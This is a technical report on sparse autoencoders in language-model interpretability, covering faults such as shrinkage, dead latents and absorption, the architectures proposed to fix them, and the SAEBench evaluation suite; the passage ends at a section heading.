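# Did newer sparse autoencoder architectures fix the faults critics found?

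## What are sparse autoencoders, and which faults did critics find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network to break that activity into parts people can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain step by step how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They became popular in autumn 2023, when two research groups published results from applying them to language models. Over the next two years, researchers described a series of faults in these early SAEs. Often the same researchers also designed new variants, some of them to fix a particular fault.

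### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to interpret the network by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

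One explanation starts from the idea that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The whole vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if the directions may overlap a little. In superposition, a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which would account for the mixture of things it fires on.

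When features overlap, a reading of one feature's strength also picks up a trace of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference stays manageable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, so a positive number indicates the first and a negative number the second. The reading goes wrong only when both are active at once. As the features become rarer, a decoder that can cut off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The gap persists in larger spaces. To read back every combination of active features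 with one linear map, a network needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of features, while methods that exploit sparsity can work with a number that grows roughly in proportion to it.

Interpreting a trained network is harder than the task these decoders face, because the feature directions aren't given and have to be found from the activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as sparse dictionary learning, a known mathematical problem in which the goal is to find a set of directions such that every activation vector is close to a sum of a few of them.

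Bricken and colleagues write that such a decomposition would let researchers work out how much each feature contributes to an output, watch a network for the activation of a particular feature, or change the network's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down. The group had first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They got neurons to fire one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because a model can lower its training loss by using one neuron ambiguously for several features. They then chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because SAEs can handle very large datasets, and because an algorithm that is too powerful might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

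### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f(x), and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x, the reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec from the input, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, and adds another constant vector b_enc. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives f(x). Each number in f(x) is the activation of one latent, and a latent is active, or fires, when its activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, which is a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds up the results. Early papers use "feature" both for latents and for the concepts in the studied network. This report uses "feature" only for the concepts, so that we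 can ask whether a given latent captures any feature.

The early SAEs learn their weights by minimising a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the summed strength of the active latents multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use all its latents on every input. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training can't reduce it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss also needs a constraint on the decoder. If the decoder's columns could grow freely, training could halve every latent activation and double every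 column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every column's length at one.

An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation.

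An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows all three. The SAE has three latents with the unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Its encoder measures how far the input extends along each direction, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero.

| Input | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | first, at 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 4) | second, at 3 | (0, 3) | 1 |
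| (3, 4) | first, at 2; second, at 3 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| (−6, −8) | third, at 9 | (−5.4, −7.2) | 1 |

The width is 3, one more than the number of dimensions. Five activations over four inputs give an L0 of 1.25. The four inputs average to (0, 0), so guessing the average every time would give a total squared error of 9 + 16 + 25 + 100 = 150. The SAE's total squared error is 5, so the variance explained is 1 − 5/150, or about 97%. A fourth latent that never fired would raise the width to 4 without changing the L0 or the variance explained.

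Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Their best-known examples come from the SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. A human rater scored latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median sample from the latents scored 12. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained his own SAE on another one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to hold up.

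### The faults

The complaint about dead latents goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues reported in October 2023 that some latents stop firing during training, even across many inputs. These latents take up width and contribute nothing.

The same paper described feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one as the SAE's width grows. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 (an encoding of binary data as letters and digits), the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues presented this as a discovery about how networks arrange related features, and suggested that it makes the choice of width less critical than it might seem.

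Critics next raised the problem of shrinkage, in early 2024. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) showed that SAEs systematically underestimate how strongly their latents should be active, because the L1 penalty falls as the activations get smaller. In the worked example above, every active latent is too weak by exactly 1, and with λ = 2 this gives a lower average loss (10.75) than perfect reconstruction (12).

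In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported results from training SAEs of many sizes in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A curve with a constant error term, which extra latents would never remove, fitted their results substantially better than a curve without one. That October, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this remaining error, the part that SAEs leave out, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* and called it "dark matter".

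In September 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a more specific latent for that word carries the "starts with S" direction instead. They traced the effect to the pressure for sparsity when one feature implies another. They do not regard ordinary splitting as the same kind of fault, because a researcher can find both latents, such as one for words with a capital L and one for words with a small l, and combine them. With absorption, a latent that looks reliable fails to fire on some of the tokens it should.

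Bricken and colleagues had noticed similar gaps in 2023. Their Arabic latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. They interpreted such gaps as related latents each covering some of the cases. Chanin and colleagues later gave a cause for the pattern and a test for it, and warned that somebody who relied on a single latent to detect deceptive behaviour, say, could miss cases without any sign that something was wrong.

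*Feature Hedging* (May 2025) later added feature hedging to the list of faults. An SAE with too few latents to represent correlated features separately mixes them into one latent. This problem is worse in narrower SAEs, so reducing the width is not a simple fix for splitting and absorption.

### The remedies and their dates

Most of these critics were building SAEs themselves and published a remedy along with the complaint. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, a procedure they called resampling. Wright and Sharkey added an adjustable scaling factor for each latent and then trained part of the finished SAE a little further without the sparsity penalty.

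Other remedies changed the design. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues selects which latents fire separately from estimating how strongly they fire, and applies the penalty only to the selection. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction. To prevent dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that uses dead latents to model the remaining error.

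In July 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed with the JumpReLU SAE. Each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it and its full value above it. The penalty depends on how many latents are active rather than how strongly they activate. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced p-annealing, which gradually changes the penalty during training from L1 towards a count of active latents. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input. In December 2024 they presented the Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, and also from successively larger groups that include them, up to the full set. This discourages general latents from becoming more specific.

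The table below puts complaints and designs in order of appearance.

| Date | Fault described | Remedy or variant proposed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dead latents, feature splitting (Bricken and colleagues) | Resampling |
| Early 2024 | Shrinkage (Wright and Sharkey) | Rescaling and further training |
| April 2024 | | Gated SAE (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) |
| June 2024 | Constant error term (Gao and colleagues) | TopK SAE, new initialisation, auxiliary loss |
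| July 2024 | | JumpReLU SAE |
| August 2024 | | P-annealing |
| September 2024 | Absorption (Chanin and colleagues) | |
| October 2024 | Dark matter (Engels and colleagues) | Two ways of reducing part of the error |
| December 2024 | | Matryoshka SAE |
| May 2025 | Hedging (*Feature Hedging*) | Modified Matryoshka SAE |

The order matters for any verdict. TopK and JumpReLU appeared in June and July 2024, before anyone had named absorption, so a high rate of absorption in a TopK SAE is a fact about the design but not a broken promise. The Matryoshka SAE came three months after the absorption paper, and its inventors did offer it as an answer. Sorted by fault, the claims look like this:

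| Fault | Remedy offered | Who claimed it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Rescaling latents, then training without the penalty | Wright and Sharkey |
| Shrinkage | Gated SAE | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| Shrinkage | TopK SAE | Gao and colleagues |
| Shrinkage | JumpReLU SAE | Rajamanoharan and co-workers, July 2024 |
| Dead latents | Resampling | Bricken and colleagues |
| Dead latents | Mirrored initialisation and auxiliary loss | Gao and colleagues |
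| Splitting and absorption | Matryoshka SAE | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
| Hedging | Modified Matryoshka SAE | *Feature Hedging* |
| Unexplained error | A slower search for the best latent activations; predictions from SAEs on earlier parts of the network | Engels and colleagues |

Transcoders do not fit into the table because they change the SAE's task more than they repair its faults. Jacob Dunefsky and co-workers introduced them in 2024 as sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input. They therefore model what the layer computes, while an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point.

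Most of the new SAE variants aimed first at a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, meaning a smaller reconstruction error at the same L0, so calling them remedies can overstate the intention. Fixing shrinkage and dead latents improves this trade-off, but absorption doesn't worsen it. An SAE that absorbs "starts with S" into "short" fires one latent where two would be correct, and reconstructs the input just as well. A better trade-off also doesn't guarantee interpretability. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues describe an SAE of unlimited width that could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation, but would explain nothing.

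### SAEBench

The variants were hard to compare on anything beyond that trade-off while each paper trained its own SAEs and chose its own tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a common suite of tests and trained more than 200 SAEs to run through it. The SAEs cover seven architectures: the original ReLU design, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing, and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. They have widths of 4k, 16k and 65k latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, whereas most earlier work stayed between 20 and 200. Each reconstructs activations from a middle layer of one of two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B (layer 12) or the much smaller Pythia-160M (layer 8).

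Every SAE was trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones used more computation. The L0 values were deliberately varied because many test scores rise or fall with L0, and a comparison at a single value could make a difference in sparsity look like a difference in design.

The suite has eight metrics in four groups. The concept detection group contains two, sparse probing and absorption. Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and picks the one, two or five latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone. High accuracy means that the SAE has isolated the concept without being trained on the labels. The absorption metric adapts the test of Chanin and colleagues, which identifies words where the main latents for a first letter don't fully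 represent that letter and other latents make up the difference. The adapted version also counts partial cases.

The interpretability group contains one automated metric. A language model reads examples on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Reconstruction also has one metric, loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 0 matches the model's performance with the activations deleted, and a score of 1 matches its performance with them untouched.

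Four metrics test disentanglement, that is, whether separate concepts have separate latents:

- Unlearning: the tester forces latents associated with biology text to negative values whenever they fire, then checks that the model does worse on questions about hazardous biology and as well as before on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal starts from a probe that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The tester sets a small number of gender-related latents to zero and measures how far the probe's accuracy on profession recovers.
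- Targeted probe perturbation works with several classes at once. Setting one class's latents to zero should damage the probe for that class and no other.
- RAVEL transfers latent values from one entity to another. After a successful transfer from Tokyo to Paris, the model places Paris in Japan and still answers that its inhabitants speak French.

Some SAEBench contributors also helped develop or criticize SAEs. David Chanin and Joseph Bloom worked on the absorption paper, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda on the Gated SAE, and Nanda also on the Matryoshka SAE. SAEBench's main comparisons use Gemma-2-2B at a width of 65k, because Pythia-160M probably represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for tests that depend on them. Even Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into an overall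 score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and users want different things from SAEs.

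## Did newer activation functions stop shrinkage?

None of SAEBench's eight metrics measures shrinkage directly, but the papers that introduced the Gated SAE and the TopK SAE report measurements that show no systematic underestimation. BatchTopK and JumpReLU should be free of this bias for much the same mathematical reasons, but the papers that introduced them do not test for it.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

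Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and that an input calls for this latent to be active at strength x. The encoder outputs some activation a, which cannot be negative. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The slope of the loss with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36, while the correct activation of 1 would give a total of 0.40. If x is smaller than λ/2, the latent stays at zero.

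If we replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty λ for being active, the loss is the squared error x² when the latent is inactive and λ + (x − a)² when it is active. Because λ doesn't depend on the activation a, the best activation for an active latent is exactly x, with no shrinkage. The latent should be active whenever x² exceeds λ. For λ = 0.4, the cutoff is x = √0.4, or about 0.63.

| Correct strength x | Best activation with the L1 penalty | Best activation with a cost per active latent |
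|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

Both penalties set weak latents to zero, but only L1 changes the ones that remain. It subtracts the same amount, here 0.2, from each, so a latent that should be at 0.3 loses two thirds of its strength and one that should be at 3 loses about 7%. That amount is also the cutoff below which latents are set to zero, so shrinkage gets worse as L1-trained SAEs get sparser. For example, raising the L1 cutoff to 0.63 would require raising λ to about 1.26, and a latent that should be at 1 would then fire at only 0.37.

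Statisticians knew about this bias long before SAEs. Gao and colleagues trace it to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on the LASSO, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes an L1-trained SAE as an attempt to approximate the LASSO solution in a single pass through a simple encoder.

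ReLU adds a difficulty of its own, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy model. The encoder's reading for a latent, before the activation function, is high when the corresponding feature is present. When the feature is absent, the reading is low but sometimes still positive because of interference from other features. Suppose the reading is 3 when the feature is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU lets the false readings through unless the encoder subtracts 0.5 from every reading, which also lowers the true reading to 2.5. All the newer designs can remove weak readings without lowering strong ones.

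### How the Gated SAE separates the two decisions

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their Gated paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues observe that an encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty helps with detection by making the SAE sparse, but it biases the estimates.

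A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent. With x standing for the whole activation vector again, they are

π(x) = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

m(x) = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The latent's activation is m if π is above zero, and zero otherwise. The value of π affects the output only through its sign.

Training this is awkward, because the yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient: a small change in the gate's weights usually leaves every decision as it was. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around the problem with a loss of three terms:

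L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ(x)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π(x)))‖²

The first term is the usual squared error, computed from the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values. By itself it would push every gate shut, so the third term penalizes the reconstruction error when the decoder uses the gate values as activations. The last two terms together are an ordinary L1 loss, so the gate values shrink. This doesn't harm the output, because the SAE takes its activation strengths from m.

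The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalty can't influence the decoder's directions through that term. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the term update the decoder, performance fell. They also made the two halves of the encoder share their directions and differ only in scale and offset, which adds two parameters per latent. Each training step takes 50% more computation than one for an ordinary SAE of the same width, because the decoder runs twice.

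With shared directions, a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. The two designs differ in how they learn each latent's threshold.

### How TopK and BatchTopK work without a penalty

A TopK SAE trains on squared error alone, so the loss doesn't reward shrinking the k largest activations it keeps for each input. In the one-dimensional case, the loss is just (x − a)², which is minimized at a = x.

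One drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and suggested fixing the average number instead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the n × k largest activations across each batch of n inputs. With their batch size of 4,096 and k = 32, the SAE kept 131,072 activations per batch. They found that some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. The inputs that used very few were mainly the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

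If the finished SAE still ranked activations across a batch, the latents active on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training, which they set by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches. The BatchTopK SAE then works as a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents. The switch can change which latents fire, but it doesn't reduce the activations of those that do.

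### How JumpReLU learns its thresholds

The loss of a JumpReLU SAE is the squared error plus λ for every active latent, the same per-latent penalty as in the one-dimensional example. This makes the thresholds hard to learn. Moving a latent's threshold θ slightly almost never changes which latents fire on a given input, so the gradient for θ is zero.

*Jumping Ahead* solves this by looking at the average loss over many inputs, which does change smoothly. If θ rises a little, the latent goes silent on the few inputs where its reading lay just above the old threshold. Each of these inputs saves λ and loses whatever the latent contributed to the reconstruction. For latent i the gradient is

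(E[Iᵢ | reading = θᵢ] − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is the increase in squared error from silencing the latent at its threshold, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of readings there, or how often they fall close to it. The threshold settles where the average increase in error equals λ. In the one-dimensional example, silencing a latent at its threshold adds θ² to the error, so θ settles at √λ. For λ = 0.4, that is about 0.63, the same cutoff as before.

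Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this gradient from a batch using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient for one that is zero or undefined. Only readings inside a narrow window around the threshold contribute. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer readings fall inside it, but widening it adds bias. They found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of one.

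The sparsity penalty, which counts active latents, gives a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder's weights and the decoder learn from the reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK SAE.

In theory, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs should have no overall shrinkage at the end of training. If a TopK SAE's reconstructions were 10% too weak on average, scaling up all the latent activations and the decoder's constant vector would reduce the error without changing the ranking of the latents, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. The same applies to a JumpReLU SAE, where the thresholds can grow by the same factor to keep the number of active latents unchanged. In an L1-trained SAE, scaling up the activations also increases the penalty, which is why they stay too low. This argument assumes that training has converged, and it covers only average bias, so individual activations can still be too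 strong or too weak.

### The rescaling test on Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by asking how much one would have to rescale an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the original activations. They define a number γ such that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the squared error. A value of 1 means that no rescaling would help, and a value below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. It can be computed as

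γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

In the earlier example with three latents, the squared lengths of the reconstructions add up to 107 over the four inputs, and the products x̂ · x add up to 126, so γ is about 0.85. Dividing the reconstructions by 0.85 cuts the total squared error from 5 to about 1.6. Some error remains because the penalty lowered every active latent by 1, and no single factor can restore both a latent that fell from 3 to 2 and one that fell from 10 to 9.

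Simply comparing the lengths of inputs and reconstructions would be misleading, because an SAE that misses part of the activation produces shorter reconstructions on average even if it has no bias. The formula for γ also needed a correction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the method in an online post, and a reader of the post objected that the published formula did not solve the stated minimisation. In the conference version, they thank the researcher Sam Marks for pointing out an error in the derivation.

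In the main test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and L1 SAEs on the neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, at a range of sparsity levels. They gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents so that both types used equal computation. The Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1, while γ for the L1 SAEs was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew, as the one-dimensional derivation predicts.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the same result for Pythia-2.8B, a model with many more layers. But the figure's panels are labelled with layers 6, 13, 20 and 27, the layers they studied in Gemma-7B, so it isn't clear which model the figure shows. In the abstract, they limit their claim to "typical hyper-parameter ranges".

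### How much did correcting shrinkage help?

A Gated SAE might reconstruct activations better because its activation strengths are right, or because it has learned better directions. To separate these explanations, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained L1 SAEs and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent, which is close to the repair Wright and Sharkey had proposed. This change removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement in reconstruction.

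Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better directions. An L1 penalty influences everything the SAE learns, and correcting the strengths afterwards cannot recover directions the SAE never found. In another test, the researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search to find the best few decoder directions for each input. The Gated decoders had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. The best L1 decoder was comparable to the best Gated one, but it came from an SAE trained with a much weaker penalty (its L0 was about 99, against about 20 for the Gated SAE). That fits the idea that strong L1 penalties damage the directions, although the researchers note that L1 SAEs have many barely active latents, which inflate their L0 and could explain the pattern.

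Removing shrinkage did not make latents much easier to understand. In a blinded study, raters judged whether each of 342 latents from Gated and L1 SAEs was interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (confidence interval 0 to 0.26), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The re-optimisation test on TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues tested individual activations differently. They ran the encoder on an input to find the active latents. Then, keeping those latents and the decoder fixed, they searched for the non-negative activation strengths that gave the smallest squared error. If an SAE shrinks its activations, the search should mostly raise them. In the example with three latents, the input (3, 4) activates the first two latents at 2 and 3, and the search would raise them to 3 and 4.

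The search raised activations on average in the L1-trained ReLU SAEs. In the TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and showed no tendency to go up or down. The search still noticeably improved the reconstructions of both types, so a TopK encoder doesn't find the best activation strengths either.

After this correction, the ReLU SAEs were still behind the TopK SAEs, though by less. This result agrees with the control experiment on Gated SAEs, which a different company ran on different models with different tests. Shrinkage accounted for only part of the harm done by the L1 penalty.

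The original papers leave the evidence as follows:

| Design | Why it should not shrink activations | Direct test in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE with new scale and offset | Later training corrects the strengths | Yes, in the Gated paper: shrinkage removed |
| Gated | The penalty applies only to the gate | Yes: γ close to 1 |
| TopK | There is no sparsity penalty | Yes: no average increase after re-optimisation |
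| BatchTopK | There is no sparsity penalty | No |
| JumpReLU | The penalty counts active latents | No |

Some indirect evidence also suggests that JumpReLU avoids shrinkage. The Gated SAEs with γ close to 1 use the same activation function, so the function itself evidently does not cause shrinkage. However, JumpReLU SAEs are trained with a different loss, and *Jumping Ahead* mainly evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire and how interpretable they are.

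TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did have one disadvantage in that evaluation. They have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. These make up fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE of width 131k. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that removing them might reduce JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction over Gated SAEs.

### How shrinkage misled comparisons between models

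The closest thing to a direct test of BatchTopK is a study of crosscoders. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it by further training. Each latent has one activation shared by both models and a separate decoder direction for each. Lindsey and co-workers, who introduced the method in 2024, used the lengths of these directions to look for concepts that further training had created. If a latent's direction for the base model has length zero, its concept would seem to exist only in the chat model.

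*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce such latents artificially in two ways. In a crosscoder, the penalty on a latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

The first, called Complete Shrinkage, follows from the one-dimensional derivation. Suppose a concept has strength 0.5 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the latent's activation is fixed at 1, so the lengths of its two directions represent these strengths. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces each length by 0.2, leaving 0.3 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same concept at 40% of the strength. The missing part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

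In the second, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but through other latents. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent incurs an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and so do two separate latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does favor it, because only a limited number of latents can be active, and one shared latent takes up one place where two separate latents take up two.

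Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling, based on Wright and Sharkey's rescaling, to measure how often this happens. They take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of its chat direction that best explains the base model's activations. Then they do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first multiple by the second. The ratio is near zero if the latent is specific to the chat model and near one if both models contain it equally. To tell the two faults apart, they repeat the calculation separately on the reconstructions and on the reconstruction errors. Complete Shrinkage should show up in the errors and Latent Decoupling in the reconstructions.

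They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. Based on the lengths of their directions, 3,176 latents in the L1 crosscoder appeared exclusive to the chat model, many more than in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most of these 3,176 latents failed the test. Their ratios for the errors reached about 0.5, and many of their ratios for the reconstructions were as high as those of latents clearly shared by both models. L1 crosscoders trained independently by another group had the same problems.

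In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the ratios for the errors were almost zero, and the ratios for the reconstructions did not overlap with those of shared latents. Compared with the L1 crosscoder, it had fewer latents that looked exclusive to the chat model but more that really were. Minder and colleagues could interpret many of these, including latents for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal. They could also use the lengths to find latents that help explain the difference between the two models' predictions, whereas with L1 they needed Latent Scaling.

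The near-zero ratios for the errors are good evidence that BatchTopK avoids the extreme form of shrinkage, in which a direction disappears. But they come from one pair of models and do not measure whether the remaining strengths are exactly right. In this study, shrinkage would have led researchers to conclude that further training had created thousands of concepts, most of which the base model already had. An activation that is 20% too low may not matter much, though, to somebody who only wants to know what a latent responds to.

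### Shrinkage in more recent research

By 2026 many researchers treated shrinkage as a solved problem. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK SAEs specifically to reduce shrinkage and assumes that they do. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition has a chapter on how feature recovery fails, with headings for splitting, absorption, hedging and dark matter, among others, but none for shrinkage.

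Chaudhry and colleagues are an exception. They accept that the newer designs deal with shrinkage, but object to the abrupt cutoffs, which make the SAE non-differentiable and, in their view, leave more latents dead. Their alternative keeps an L1 penalty but weights it separately for each latent. The weight falls as the latent's average activation rises, so the penalty nearly disappears for consistently active latents. A second penalty, on the squared activations, makes training more stable.

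According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the changing weights eliminate shrinkage, but their formulas suggest that some should remain. In one dimension, with a weight w and coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ for the two penalties, the best activation is (x − λ₁w) / (1 + 2λ₂). Even if w falls to zero, the second penalty makes every activation too small by a constant factor, about 9% if λ₂ is 0.05. They acknowledge that such penalties increase shrinkage in ordinary regression, and they attribute a small loss of variance explained in one of their experiments to shrinkage. The weights also depend on each latent's average activation over all inputs, including those where it doesn't fire. A latent that fires strongly but rarely therefore has a low average and gets a heavy penalty. Many of the latents that interest researchers, such as the one for Arabic script, fire on only a small fraction of tokens.

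## Do latents still die?

Latents still die, and how many die now depends largely on the network under study. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs of the same width and sparsity on language, vision, protein and genomic models. They could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but for many of the protein and vision models, even the best settings left most latents dead.

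### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, so a weight whose gradient is always zero never changes. Let rᵢ be the encoder's reading for latent i before the activation function, wᵢ the latent's encoder weights and dᵢ its decoder direction. In a ReLU SAE, the gradients of the loss L on one input are

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂fᵢ) × (x − b_dec) if rᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

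∂L/∂dᵢ = −2 fᵢ (x − x̂)

When the reading is below zero, the first gradient is zero because ReLU is flat there, and the second is zero because the activation fᵢ is zero. If the reading is below zero on every input, training never changes either half of the latent.

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die despite having positive readings, if they are never among the k largest. Similarly, a JumpReLU latent is dead if its readings never reach its threshold.

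A dead latent can become active again if another part of the SAE changes. A change in b_dec, the constant vector that the encoder subtracts from every input, may raise the latent's pre-activation above zero. In a TopK SAE, the live latents' pre-activations may also fall until the dead latent's is among the k largest.

Dead latents make an SAE narrower than it looks. In an example from Simon and colleagues, an SAE with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Each live latent may then have to cover several concepts, which is the problem SAEs are supposed to solve. Training a wider SAE to compensate is hard to plan because the share of dead latents varies so much. In ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones with the same settings.

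### Four ways to keep latents alive

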